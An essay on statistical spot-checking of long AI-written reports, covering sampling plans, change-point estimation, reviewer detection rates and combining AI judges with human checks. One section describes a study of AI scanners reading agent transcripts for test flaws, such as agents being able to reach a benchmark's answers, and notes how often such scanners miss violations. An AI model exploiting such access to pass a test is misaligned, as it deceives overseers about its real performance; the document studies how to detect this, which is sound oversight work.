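A short burst of errors may also trigger an alarm. Crowder applied a stricter CUSUM to past production of an electronic part and got an alarm around part 1,800, after four failures within 61 parts. The problem didn't persist, and the failure rate over the whole production run was only 0.2%. So after an alarm, the reviewer should check somewhat further ahead before concluding that everything from there on is bad.

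A reviewer with 100 checks can't check every claim in the example report up to the rise. They could instead check one random claim from each run of ten, in reading order, and score those. Each check stands for ten claims, so the delay before an alarm is ten times as long in claims. The alarm comes by claim 810 about half the time, and about a quarter of the time it doesn't come at all in the last 400 claims. The chance of a false alarm in the first 600 claims is about one in 15. By claim 810, half of the bad part has gone by, which is a serious loss for a user who could have stopped an agent but matters little for a finished document.

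The alarm comes after the error rate rises, so the reviewer has to work backwards to find the change point. A simple estimate is the last claim before the alarm at which the score was zero. Emura and Ho (2016), in *A decision theoretic approach to change point estimation*, trace this method to a 1954 paper by Page. The usual alternative is *maximum likelihood*, which picks the change point that makes the observed results most probable. In their simulations, the last zero was more accurate than maximum likelihood when the later error rate matched the rate the scores assumed. When the later rate was higher, the last zero tended to come too early and maximum likelihood slightly too late. A weighted average of the two estimates was the least biased in most cases.

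The simulations used 50 items at every step, far more information than a thin sample provides. With one check in every ten claims and an error rate of 8%, the first late error usually takes several checks to appear, and the last zero comes just before it. In the example report, the estimate would typically be about 100 claims too late.

### Searching a finished document

When the whole document is available, a reviewer can search in two stages. The first checks a thin, even sample to find roughly where the error rate rises, and the second puts the remaining checks around that place. *Change-point estimation under adaptive sampling* (2009) shows that, with a large enough sample, this method locates a change more precisely than a single-stage sample of the same size, and that the advantage grows with sample size. In its simulations with only 20 or 50 points, spacing the first-stage points evenly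 improved the estimate further.

*Intelligent sampling for multiple change-points in exceedingly long time series* (2017) gives a rule for splitting the sample between the two stages. For a series of N points, the first stage should take about √N of them, and the second should take every point within some multiple of √N on either side of the estimated change-point. For 1,000 claims, √N is about 32.

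This works better when the rise is larger. If the late error rate were 50% instead of 8%, and the 32 checks were evenly spaced, one about every 31 claims, at least one of the first two checks after the change would find an error three times out of four. Checking the 60 or so claims before that error would then usually show where the errors begin, for a total of under 100 checks.

Finding where errors begin is even easier if one slip makes every later value wrong, as in a running total that nobody corrects. The reviewer checks the middle value. If it is right, the slip came later; otherwise, the slip came at that point or earlier. Each check halves the range, so ten checks are enough to find the first wrong value among 1,000. This method needs a reliable way to check a value without redoing the earlier steps, and it fails if the agent sometimes gets back to the right value by itself.

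At the example report's error rates, the reviewer learns very little from the first stage. Its 32 checks find 1.2 errors on average, and a single error at claim 700 could come from a bad last third or from a good document. Raising the first stage to 50 checks puts 20 of them in the last 400 claims, but those 20 still find no errors about 19% of the time.

More checks in the second stage can't fully make up for having too few in the first. *M-estimation in multistage sampling procedures* (2014) studies how to split a fixed budget when the change is small, and its method requires a second-stage interval wide enough to contain the change point with high probability. With so few first-stage checks in the example report, that interval would be several hundred claims wide, so the second-stage checks wouldn't be much more concentrated than the first.

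Even a reviewer who checked every claim could place the change only to within a few dozen claims. Under the scores above, it takes about 30 late claims on average before the results are 20 times as probable at an 8% error rate as at 1%. With 100 checks, it is more realistic to identify which third or half of the report is bad.

The simplest version of the search also assumes a single jump. If the error rate rises gradually, there is no exact change point, and the estimate will fall somewhere along the rise. A hard section in the middle has two change points, one where the errors begin and one where they stop. Repeated halving can miss such a section, but an evenly spaced sample will probably hit it if it is long enough.

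### Checking the end first

If late claims are the most likely to be wrong, checking can start with them. Suppose the error rate can rise through the document but never falls. Then no earlier part has a higher error rate than the last tenth, so an upper bound for the last tenth also holds for the rest of the document. If 36 random checks in the last tenth are all correct, the upper bound is 8% for every part of the report.

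Thirty-six clean checks spread at random over the whole document would also bound the overall error rate at 8%, without any assumption about where the errors are, but one section could still be much worse. If the error rate never drops as the document goes on, 36 clean checks in the last section rule that out, whereas testing ten sections separately would take 360.

Checking the last tenth is also a quick way to reject a document with a bad ending. In the example report, 36 checks in the last tenth find no errors at most about 5% of the time, compared with about 25% for 36 checks spread over the whole report. The error rate found in the last tenth is an estimate for that part only.

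The shortcut fails if the hard part is in the middle. A report could have errors in 15% of claims 401 to 600 and 1% of all the others, which gives 38 errors in total, the same as the example report. Thirty-six checks in its last tenth would find no errors about 70% of the time, and the reviewer would then put an upper bound of 8% on the error rate in the middle section, where the true rate is 15%.

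The end of a report may not have the most errors, because the evidence for a steady rise is mixed and errors also depend on content. The last tenth may be a conclusion that repeats earlier points or a list of standard definitions, and either is probably easier to get right than a cost table in chapter five. A reviewer who starts at the end should at least choose the last stretch of new, substantive claims.

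The assumption is also worth testing. If the reviewer spreads the other 64 of 100 checks evenly over the first 900 claims, about 14 checks fall in the imagined hard section, and the reviewer has about a 90% chance of finding at least one error there. One error doesn't prove the section is bad, but it is a good reason to check more claims nearby.

### Repairing the document from the change point

Once the reviewer has a rough change point, the choice is between checking everything after it and having the AI write that part again.

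Either way, it is better to start too early than too late. In the example report, starting 100 claims too early means checking or replacing 100 claims that contain about one error, while starting 100 claims too late leaves about eight errors in place. A thin sample tends to give too late an estimate of where the error rate rises, so the reviewer can check every claim backwards from the estimate until 50 in a row are correct. This is Dodge's first step in reverse. If the estimate is 115 claims too late, this check stops too soon only about one time in ten.

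Checking every claim is the safer choice when the sources are available and the bad part is short. Checking the last 400 claims of the example report, at 25 minutes each, would take one person about four working weeks. That might be worthwhile for a safety report, but few people would do it for a market summary.

Regeneration takes much less work, but it only helps if whatever caused the errors changes. If the AI ran out of good sources, a second attempt from the same material will probably fail in the same place. If the length of the task caused the errors, a new session with only the sources for that part could help, as could splitting the part into shorter tasks. When one wrong value has spread through an agent's record, the reviewer should correct it before having the agent redo the steps that depend on it.

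The new text also needs its own random sample, because the earlier checks were of claims that no longer exist. An upper bound of 8% on the error rate is too high, because that rate made the old part unacceptable. Lowering the bound to 2% takes about 150 checks that find no errors, which is more than the reviewer's entire original budget.

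## Errors that reviewers and AI judges miss

The calculations so far assume that reviewers notice every wrong claim they check. In practice, reviewers miss some errors, and random sampling doesn't prevent this. Someone who checks all 1,000 claims in a report but misses a third of the errors will get an error rate that is a third too low.

Two numbers describe how well a reviewer checks. The *detection rate* is the share of errors in the checked claims that the reviewer notices. The *false alarm rate* is the share of correct claims that the reviewer marks as errors.

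### Correcting the error rate

Let p be the true error rate, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate. On average, the reviewer will find

observed rate = d × p + f × (1 − p).

Solving for p gives the standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

p = (observed rate − f) / (d − f).

Suppose the reviewer of the example report notices 90% of the errors in the first 600 claims but only 60% in the last 400, and raises no false alarms. The late errors might be harder to spot, or the reviewer might be tired by then.

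| Part | True error rate | Rate the reviewer finds |
|---|---|---|
| First 600 claims | 1% | 0.9% |
| Last 400 claims | 8% | 4.8% |
| Whole report | 3.8% | 2.5% |

The error rate now seems to rise about fivefold instead of eightfold. The report's chance of passing also rises, from 9% to about 28% if the reviewer checks 100 random claims and tolerates one error.

A reviewer can recover the true error rate of 3.8% by dividing each part's observed rate by that part's detection rate, then averaging the results weighted by the size of each part. A reviewer who measured the detection rate only in the early part and applied it to the whole report would estimate 2.7%.

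False alarms push the estimate up. They matter most when the error rate is low, because nearly all the claims are then correct and any of them can be wrongly flagged. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the correction with an AI judge that catches 70% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. On the example report, that judge would flag about 12% of the claims, three times the true error rate. A human reviewer can remove most false alarms by rechecking every claim marked as wrong, which is only a handful in a sample of 100, and then divide the rate of confirmed errors by the detection rate.

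### When half the errors go unnoticed

Missed errors also make a clean sample less reassuring. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues measured this effect in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (July 2026). They used AI scanners to read transcripts of AI agents taking tests and look for flaws in the tests themselves, such as an answer left where the agent could find it. They calculated how many transcripts must come back clean to rule out a violation rate of 5% with 95% confidence.

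The calculation is the one behind the rule of three, with d × p in place of p. The reviewer needs the smallest n for which

(1 − d × p)^n ≤ 0.05.

To rule out a 5% violation rate with 95% confidence, a reviewer who notices every violation needs 59 clean transcripts, while one who misses half of them needs 119. At low error rates, n checks with detection rate d are equivalent to about n × d perfect checks, so halving the detection rate doubles the number of checks needed. (The paper also gives 99 and 199 transcripts for ruling out 2.5%, but those figures fit a limit of 3%, and the formula gives 119 and 239 for 2.5%.) In the last part of the example report, where the reviewer notices 60% of errors, ruling out an 8% error rate takes 61 clean checks instead of 36.

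This assumes no false alarms, which Mohl and colleagues justify by having people confirm every violation. It was also realistic to assume that their scanners missed half the violations. The table gives the scanners' detection rates, measured against human graders.

| Flaw in the test | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Flagged by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can get at the answer | 70% | 42% | 75% |
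| Unclear answer format | 25% | 45% | 61% |
| Answer is easy to guess | 93% | 44% | 93% |
| Broken tools | 74% | 17% | 78% |

Counting a flag from either model raised detection but caused false alarms on 13 to 20% of the transcripts without a violation. Newer models may do better. The detection rates are uncertain because the graders confirmed only 10 to 62 violations of each type. For example, the 95% range for GPT-5.4's detection rate on broken tools runs from 42% to 100%. The graders could also see the scanners' output, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

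To measure a detection rate, Mohl and colleagues recommend using about 100 known errors, which gives an estimate within roughly ten percentage points. If one transcript in ten contains an error, someone has to read about 1,000 transcripts to collect that many.

### Planting errors

Planting errors is a much quicker way to estimate a reviewer's detection rate than waiting for real ones. A colleague changes some claims known to be correct into false ones, records their positions and mixes them into the reviewer's list. The share that the reviewer notices is the estimate. The planted errors don't count towards the document's error rate, and the colleague has to restore the original text afterwards.

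The planted errors should resemble the ones the AI makes. When Mohl and colleagues planted violations while developing their scanners, the scanners nearly always caught agents told to reveal their access to the answer, but real agents rarely make it so obvious. Having an AI rate each error's subtlety doesn't solve the problem. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) did this for 2,092 flawed answers, and the ratings only weakly predicted which flaws AI judges would miss (a correlation of about −0.1). Real errors from the same AI's earlier reports are probably the best ones to plant.

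Planting several kinds of error also helps, because a reviewer can be good at catching one kind and very bad at catching another. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) planted 145 errors in research manuscripts, including numbers in the abstract that contradicted the results and conclusions that reversed the findings. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), an AI checked a table of information taken from published documents. It caught one of ten wrong publication dates and one of four irrelevant passages, but none of the 40 entries that the researchers had moved to the wrong row or column.

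The reviewer shouldn't know how many errors to expect. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) tested AI proofreaders with and without this information. When the prompt gave GPT-5.4 the expected number of errors, its score for reporting the right number rose from 0.58 to 0.99, but its score for finding the right errors stayed at 0.20.

A small number of planted errors gives only a rough detection rate. If a reviewer finds 12 of 20 errors planted in the last part of a report, the estimate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval is 36% to 81%. An observed late error rate of 4.8% could then mean a true rate from 6% to 13%, and chance variation in the sample widens that range further. Each planted error also uses up a check, so it makes more sense for someone with 100 checks to pool results from several documents. A team that reviews a similar report every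 week could plant ten late errors each time and have 100 after ten weeks.

### Planting late and shuffling the order

Colleagues should plant errors late in the document as well as early, since the code-review experiment suggests that people may miss more of the late ones. The error rate in each part should then be corrected using the detection rate for that part. If a colleague plants equal numbers of errors in both parts of the example report and pools the results, the detection rate is 75% and the corrected error rate is 3.3%, which is still too low because most of the real errors are in the part where the reviewer misses a larger share.

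Shuffling the order of review can make the detection rate more even between early and late claims. Suppose the reviewer of the example report does worse on late claims only because of fatigue. If the claims come in random order, the reviewer is equally tired, on average, when checking either part, and catches about 78% of the errors in each. The reviewer still misses errors and finds an overall error rate of about 3%, but now correctly finds that the late part's error rate is eight times the early part's.

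Shuffling the claims won't help if the late ones are harder to check, for instance because they combine several sources. If the reviewer still misses more of the errors planted in late claims than in early ones after shuffling, the late claims are probably harder.

### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

Two people can also estimate their detection rates without planting anything, by checking the same claims separately. Say the first finds a errors, the second finds b, and m of these are the same. If the second reviewer is equally likely to notice any error, whether or not the first noticed it, then the share of the first reviewer's errors that the second also found, m/a, estimates the second reviewer's detection rate. The total number of errors is then about

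total = a × b / m,

and the number that both missed is about

missed by both = (a − m) × (b − m) / m.

Ecologists use the same method to count animals, by catching some, marking them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch.

For example, two reviewers check all of the last 400 claims in the example report. One finds 20 errors and the other finds 16, including 10 that the first also found. The estimated total is 20 × 16 / 10 = 32, which is the true number. Together they found 26 different errors, so neither found the other six. The first reviewer found 10 of the 16 errors that the second found, a detection rate of about 63%. The second found 10 of the first's 20, or 50%. The method needs a fair number of errors that both reviewers found, so it won't work on a random sample of 100 claims with about four errors.

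The estimate is too low when both reviewers tend to miss the same hard errors. Suppose 16 of the 32 errors are easy, and each reviewer notices 95% of them. The other 16 are hard, and each reviewer notices 25%. Each reviewer still finds 60% of all the errors, or about 19 on average, but about 15 of those are the same. The formula gives a total of about 24, which suggests that only one error was missed by both reviewers, when the actual number is about nine.

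Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for this overlap. If two checkers miss shares u and v of the errors, the share that both miss is

u × v + ρ × √(u × (1 − u) × v × (1 − v)),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. With miss rates of 10% and 5%, the overlap is 0.5% if the misses are independent, but it can be as high as 5%. In the example with easy and hard errors, ρ is about 0.5. The two-reviewer estimate assumes that it is zero, so it is safest to read the result as a minimum.

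AI judges can also make the same mistakes as one another. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge the same true and false claims, and the correlation between two models' errors averaged about 0.25. They also used simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly.

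Asking the same model again is even less useful. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) asked seven small and medium-sized open models to judge each answer ten times. On the main set of answers, a model's ten verdicts on an answer held as much information as one to two independent verdicts. A statistical model that treated the repeated verdicts as independent underestimated the judge's total error rate in all 42 settings.

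### An AI judge for every claim, people for some

An AI judge can read all 1,000 claims in a report while people check a random part. The reviewer can combine the two like this:

1. The judge marks every claim as right or wrong.
2. People check a random sample without seeing the judge's verdicts.
3. The reviewer adjusts the error rate in the human sample according to how many of its claims the judge flagged.

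*How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* explains why people shouldn't see an AI judge's verdicts before making their own. They tend to agree with the AI even when it is wrong, especially under time pressure.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, describes a common formula for the third step. Applied to error rates, it is

estimate = human rate in sample + λ × (judge's rate in document − judge's rate in sample).

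If the judge flags 5% of the document but 8% of the sample, the sample probably has more errors than average, so the formula lowers the estimate. The judge's bias cancels out because it affects both rates equally. The weight λ (lambda) depends on how well the judge's verdicts predict the human ones. If the judge is useless, λ is zero, which leaves the ordinary human estimate.

A good AI judge can greatly reduce the number of human reviews needed. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* calculates that 65 human reviews and 2,000 AI ratings can replace 200 human reviews if the AI ratings explain 70% of the variation in the human ones. Even with more AI ratings, at least 60 human reviews would still be needed.

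Explaining 70% of the variation is hard when errors are rare. On the example report, a judge would have to catch about 83% of the errors and flag only 0.5% of the correct claims. A judge that catches 90% of early errors and 60% of late ones, and flags 3% of correct claims, explains only about 27% of the variation. Combining its verdicts with 100 human checks gives an estimate about as precise as 133 human checks alone. That is with the best λ for this judge, about 0.45; with λ = 1, the verdicts would make the estimate slightly worse than the human sample alone.

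Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can't reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. That limit applies here because the judge in this example gets about 4.2% of its verdicts wrong, while the model that wrote the report got 3.8% of its claims wrong.

The judge is more useful for finding errors to fix. It flags about 54 claims in the example report, and about 25 of them are wrong. The table compares three ways to use 100 human checks, assuming that people notice every error in the claims they check.

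| Human checks | Standard error, in points | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random claims, no judge | 1.81 | 4 |
| 100 random claims, adjusted with the judge's verdicts | 1.54 | 4 |
| All 54 flagged claims and 46 random unflagged ones | 1.61 | 25 |

The last option estimates the error rate about as well as the second and finds six times as many errors, but it works only if the judge raises few false alarms. In *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026), a panel of AI models caught 97.4% of the errors in a set of translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language. It also flagged about a third of the translations that the author considered valid. At the same rates, the panel would flag about 350 claims in the example report, of which 37 would be wrong. The chosen set had unusually many difficult cases, so the panel might raise fewer false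 alarms on ordinary text.

### Testing a limit with an imperfect judge

A judge can also help decide whether an error rate is below a limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use a small set of human labels to measure the judge's detection and false alarm rates. They then convert the limit on the true error rate, L, into a limit on the share of items the judge flags:

judge's limit = f + (d − f) × L.

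They lower this limit further to allow for uncertainty in d and f. The output passes if the judge flags less than that.

The main simulation used 100 human labels, 10,000 judge labels and a limit of 25%. The test kept the risk of passing a bad model near the chosen 5%. It was more likely to pass a good model than a test using only the 100 human labels if the judge was good, but less likely if the judge was poor.

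Feng and colleagues derive the exact condition under which the judge helps, and it is harder to meet when errors are rare. For the example report's 3.8% error rate and a limit of 8%, a judge that catches 90% of errors must flag no more than about 1.5% of the correct claims. If it flags 3%, the reviewer does better using the human labels alone. The judge's detection rate is also hard to measure, because 100 random claims from the example report contain only about four errors. Planted errors could provide more cases to test it on.

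### If the judge is weakest where the author is weakest

An AI judge might miss the most errors in the sections where the model that wrote the output makes the most, if both models lack the same knowledge. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because they accept a wrong answer when they would have given the same one. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models get better, though only slightly more so on harder questions.

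AI judges' accuracy varies a lot by subject. Fiedler measured the gap between detection and false alarm rates, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. When Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, judged answers from the older Gemma 3, the gap was 0.64 in mathematics and 0.18 in biology. For answers from Qwen 2.5, it was 0.67 in mathematics and 0.53 in biology. Someone who tested the judge only on mathematics would seriously overestimate its accuracy in biology, particularly on Gemma 3's answers.

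Giving the judge the sources may reduce the problem. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that judges miss defects when they can't see the evidence. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tested three AI judges on answers that relied on supplied passages. The judges did about as well on their own model's answers (a combined score of 84.4 out of 100) as on other models' answers (83.4). So a judge can be useful even if the same model wrote the output, at least when it can compare each claim with a text.

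These studies don't establish that a judge is usually weakest in the author's worst sections, but the possibility is likely enough to plan for. In the example report, the judge described above would flag 3.9% of the early claims and 7.6% of the late ones, so the error rate would appear to roughly double when it actually rises eightfold. The judge would miss 13 or 14 errors, nearly all of them in the late claims.

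Checking the claims an AI judge flags can't reveal the errors it missed. The reviewer also has to check random unflagged claims in every part of the report, and more of them where the judge is likely to miss errors. If the reviewer in the example uses the 46 spare checks on unflagged claims drawn from the whole report, the chance of finding at least one missed error is about 50%. Using 36 of them on the late part and 10 on the early part raises that chance to about 73% and reduces the standard error of the overall estimate from 1.61 to 1.22 points.

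*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* gives an example with two strata of 500 items, where the AI judge explains 80% of the variation in human ratings in the first stratum and 30% in the second. The smallest plan that matches the precision of 200 human reviews puts 33 reviews in the first stratum and 61 in the second. A plan with 150 and 45 is equally precise but needs more than twice as many reviews. The calculation assumes that human ratings vary equally in both strata. If errors are also more common where the judge is weak, Neyman allocation would shift even more checks there.

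All these methods treat the human verdicts as correct. If people notice only 60% of the late errors they check, combining their verdicts with an AI judge's will make the estimated error rate more precise, but it will still be too low. Some of the planted errors should therefore go into the human sample, especially among the late claims that the judge has passed.

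## Five sampling plans compared on four error patterns

Suppose five reviewers each have time to check 100 claims in a document of 1,000, of which 38 are wrong. They use their checks as follows:

1. the first 100 claims
2. 100 claims drawn at random
3. every tenth claim, from a random start
4. 36 random claims from the first 600 and 64 from the last 400, the best split for the example report
5. ten runs of ten neighbouring claims, at random places that don't overlap

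The comparison uses four documents. In the "even" document, the 38 errors are scattered at random. The second document is the example report. In the "hard middle" document, 29 of the 100 claims from 401 to 500 are wrong, as are 9 of the other 900. In the "burst" document, claims 101 to 138 are all wrong and the rest are right.

The first table gives the average number of errors found.

| Plan | Even | Example report | Hard middle | Burst |
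|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 3.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 100 at random | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Every tenth | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 36 and 64 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Ten runs | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

Three of the plans average 3.8 on all four error patterns because they give each claim about a one in ten chance of being checked. Their results still vary by different amounts, which affects whether a document passes. The second table gives each document's chance of passing if the reviewer tolerates one error.

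| Plan | Even | Example report | Hard middle | Burst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 9% | 74% | 74% | 100% |
| 100 at random | 9% | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| Every tenth | 9% | 9% | 7% | 0% |
| 36 and 64 | 9% | 2% | 23% | 32% |
| Ten runs | 9% | 12% | 27% | 60% |

### Why the results differ

Checking the first 100 claims works only on the even document. It does worst on the burst, which begins at claim 101, so the reviewer finds no errors however often they repeat the check.

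The 36 and 64 plan finds the most errors in the example report because it was built for that report. In the hard middle document, 34 of the 38 errors are in the first 600 claims, where this plan makes only 36 checks. The burst in the burst document is in the same part. Weighting keeps the estimated error rate unbiased, but its standard error is about 2.4 percentage points on both documents, compared with 1.9 for a simple random sample. The pass rule also works less well, because it counts errors without weights. A reviewer who uses unequal sampling should set a separate limit for each part.

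Checking every tenth claim always catches the burst. Eight of the ten possible starting points turn up four errors and the other two turn up three, so the document never passes. If only five claims in a row were wrong, this plan would catch one of them 50% of the time, compared with 41% for 100 random checks.

Food safety research on detecting patches of contamination seems to disagree about whether evenly spaced (systematic) samples work better than random ones. *Distributions of microorganisms in foods and their impact on food safety* calculated that systematic sampling detects localised contamination better. Quintanilla Portillo, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *A Validated Preharvest Sampling Simulation*, preferred random sampling. They simulated taking 60 samples from a one-acre field of leafy greens with one to six contaminated patches. As the number of patches grew, the median chance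 that the field passed fell from about 90% to 63% with random sampling and from about 100% to 75% with systematic sampling, whose results also varied more.

The spacing probably explains much of the disagreement. Sixty samples in an acre are about eight metres apart on average, so the patches, each less than four metres wide, could fit between them, whereas a burst of 38 claims can't fit between checks ten claims apart. Even spacing is therefore a good way to catch long bursts, as long as the document has no pattern that repeats at the same interval.

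Systematic sampling from a single random start also gives no standard error, so ASTM's *Standard Practice for Acceptance of Evidence* suggests using several random starts. A reviewer could pick four different starting points at random among the first 40 claims and check every 40th claim from each. That is still 100 checks, and at least two of them always fall in the burst. The differences between the four sets of results then give only a rough standard error.

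Checking runs of neighbouring claims is the weakest of the plans that cover the whole document. The ten runs miss the burst entirely about 60% of the time, and about 30% of the time no run includes any of the hard middle. When a run lands in the burst, it can include up to ten errors, so the average is still 3.8.

The food studies support scattered checks. *Distribution of Cronobacter spp. in industrial batches of powdered infant formula* used data from a recalled batch in which the bacteria were unevenly distributed. Testing 300 grams as 300 small random samples instead of one large one raised the chance of detection from 38% to 100%.

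Auditors sometimes compensate for grouped samples by taking more items. The European Court of Auditors' *Assurance model* adds 20% to the sample size when auditors sample in two stages, such as choosing groups and then items within them. For runs of ten, a 20% increase would nearly make up for the mild clustering in the example report. It wouldn't be enough for the burst or for the hard middle, where ten runs are equivalent to only about 37 random checks.

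If the reviewer knows nothing about where the errors are, 100 random checks are a safe choice, and several evenly spaced sets are probably slightly better.

### A plan for a reviewer who suspects a late rise

A reviewer who weakly suspects that errors are more common in the late part can put some extra checks there without relying completely on that suspicion. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, show why complete reliance is risky. They estimated a presidential candidate's approval rate from survey data, choosing mainly people whose answers an AI model was unsure about. The model had little training data and judged its own uncertainty badly, so the targeted sample gave a less precise estimate than a random one. A mix of targeted and random sampling did better than either.

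Li and colleagues calculate the best mix from estimates of the model's errors. Someone who expects to find four errors in 100 checks has too little data for those estimates, but can choose a fixed mix instead. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) uses one to audit labels in 300 strata. It makes 40% of the draws in proportion to stratum size, which gives every stratum some chance of a check, and uses the rest partly to favour strata that look more informative.

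For a document of 1,000 claims and 100 checks, the whole plan could be:

1. **Unit.** Number the claims, count a claim as wrong if any part of it is wrong, and decide how to treat claims that no source settles.
2. **Strata.** Divide the document into four quarters of 250 claims.
3. **Checks per stratum.** Make 20 checks in each of the first two quarters and 30 in each of the last two. No quarter gets fewer than 20.
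4. **Order.** Have a computer draw the claims at random within each quarter, then shuffle all 100 into one list. Save the list before the first check and work down it without skipping.
5. **Stopping rule.** Tolerate one error in each half of the document. A half fails at its second error. Never pass a half before finishing its checks.
6. **Clusters.** When a half fails, use its remaining checks to find out how far the problem extends, and record those checks separately.

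The split in the third step is halfway between 25 checks in every quarter and a strongly targeted plan of 15, 15, 35 and 35. It finds an average of 4.4 errors in the example report, 3.2 in the hard middle document and 3.0 in the burst. The standard error of the weighted estimate is 1.8 points on the example report and at most about 2.0 on the other three, so a wrong guess about where errors concentrate makes the estimate only slightly less precise.

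Quarters of equal size avoid the extra error that can come from giving groups of different sizes the same number of checks. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* grouped a model's answers by how confident the model was, and some groups were much larger than others. With 200 checks, the typical error was 4.56 points when every group got the same number and 2.46 points when the checks were in proportion to group size. If the report has an obviously hard section, such as its cost tables, the reviewer can make that a stratum and divide the rest by position.

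The minimum of 20 is stricter than some official rules. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/67* (2023), which covers audits of EU spending programmes, requires at least 30 items in total and three in each randomly sampled stratum. If no errors are found, the upper bound on the error rate is 63% after three checks and 14% after 20.

The reviewer has to fix the split before seeing the audit results. *CleanScore* (2026), a method for auditing AI tests, allows the split to be guided by a small pilot sample but not by the final audit's results. In some *TS-Neyman* experiments, methods that treated a very small pilot's estimates as accurate had more than ten times the squared error of the best possible split.

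Under the stopping rule, the first half of the example report passes about 95% of the time and the second half fails about 93% of the time. The first half fails about 77% of the time in the hard middle document and about 84% of the time in the burst document.

The rule is strict enough that a report with 1% of its claims wrong throughout has about a one in six chance of failing in at least one half. Allowing two errors in the second half reduces that to about one in fifteen, but raises the chance that the second half of the example report passes from 7% to 22%. I would keep the stricter limit if a failure only leads to more checking, and relax it if a failure means discarding the report.

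A reviewer who also needs an error rate should finish all 100 checks instead of stopping at the second error, and do any extra checks afterwards.

### When errors cluster or a source is missing

After finding two errors in the same half of the output, the reviewer should ask whether they have the same cause. The PCAOB tells auditors to consider the nature and cause of misstatements as well as their number. If two wrong figures come from the same table, it makes sense to check the whole table, which may be quick because the source is already open. If two errors are close together but have no obvious connection, the reviewer can check the claims on either side of them, moving outwards until ten in a row are correct. If the errors are unrelated and far apart, there is no reason to search around either one.

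The reviewer leaves the extra checks out of the estimated error rate but can report a fully traced cluster on its own line in the results. Similarly, under the European Commission's rules, auditors project the random errors in the sample to everything they sampled from, then add systemic errors whose extent they have established.

In the burst document, for instance, a simple random sample of 100 might contain four of the wrong claims. A reviewer who traced the burst could report that 38 neighbouring claims were wrong and that the other 96 checks found no errors, which puts an upper bound of about 3% on the error rate in the rest of the document. Those findings are much more useful than an overall estimate of 4%. It would be wrong to dismiss the four errors as a one-off without finding where the burst began and ended.

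Some claims will cite a source that the reviewer can't open, and official rules differ on what to do. CMS, the agency that runs US Medicare, treats a sampled payment as improper if the provider doesn't supply the requested records (CMS, 2023). In exceptional cases, the European Commission lets auditors replace or exclude items that lack documents. The PCAOB tells auditors to check whether counting the missing items as wrong would change the conclusion, and to look for other evidence only if it would.

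The PCAOB's approach seems best for AI reports. A claim's source may be missing because it is behind a paywall or because the AI invented it. Replacing such claims with ones that are easier to check would remove some of the most likely errors from the sample, and ASTM forbids substitution altogether.

### What the report of a spot check should state

"We checked 100 claims and found five errors" leaves out most of what a reader needs. CMS requires enough documentation for someone else to repeat the sampling, including a record of the random numbers. That is easy to do with a spreadsheet. A report of a spot check should state:

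- which version of the document the reviewer checked, how many claims it has, and what counted as a claim and as an error
- the strata, the number of checks planned and completed in each, and the random seed, a number that lets someone else reproduce the draw
- the errors found in each stratum, with their positions and types
- the weighted error rate with its standard error, and an upper bound for each part that someone may rely on separately
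- whether the reviewer stopped early, and under what rule
- the number of claims that the reviewer couldn't check, and how the results treat them
- any checks outside the random sample, with their results listed separately
- who did the checking, and their detection rate if anyone has measured it
- what the sample couldn't reveal, such as missing studies

*Knowledge boundary probing and demand-guided intervention for LLM-based power system code generation* (2026) is a good example of planning an audit in advance. It drew its samples of AI-written programs with fixed random seeds before anyone judged them, and set the main rule for what counted as a wrongly accepted program before the formal round of review.

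Targeted checks should be reported separately from random ones. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) does this because pooling them would overstate its error rate. It audited 500 claims that an automated checker had marked as verified. People reviewed 22 claims flagged by a simple screen and 120 chosen at random from the other 478. If, hypothetically, four of the flagged claims and one of the random ones were wrong, pooling would give 5 errors in 142 checks, or 3.5%. But one error in 120 random claims implies about four in the 478, so the best estimate is about eight errors in 500, or 1.6%.

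ASTM also recommends that someone review a small part of the sample to catch mistakes in the procedure. It suggests spacing these reviews by the square root of the sample size, so with 100 checks, a colleague would repeat every tenth one. Ten repeats can show that the reviewer misunderstood what counts as an error, but they are too few to measure a detection rate.

For the example report, the main part of the statement might read:

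> We checked 100 of the 1,000 claims, drawing 20 at random from each of the first two quarters and 30 from each of the last two. The first half had no errors in 40 checks. The second half had five in 60, spread over several topics. We estimate that about 4.2% of all claims are wrong, with a standard error of about 1.8 points. The error rate could be as high as 7% in the first half and 17% in the second. We recommend using only the first half until someone rechecks the rest.

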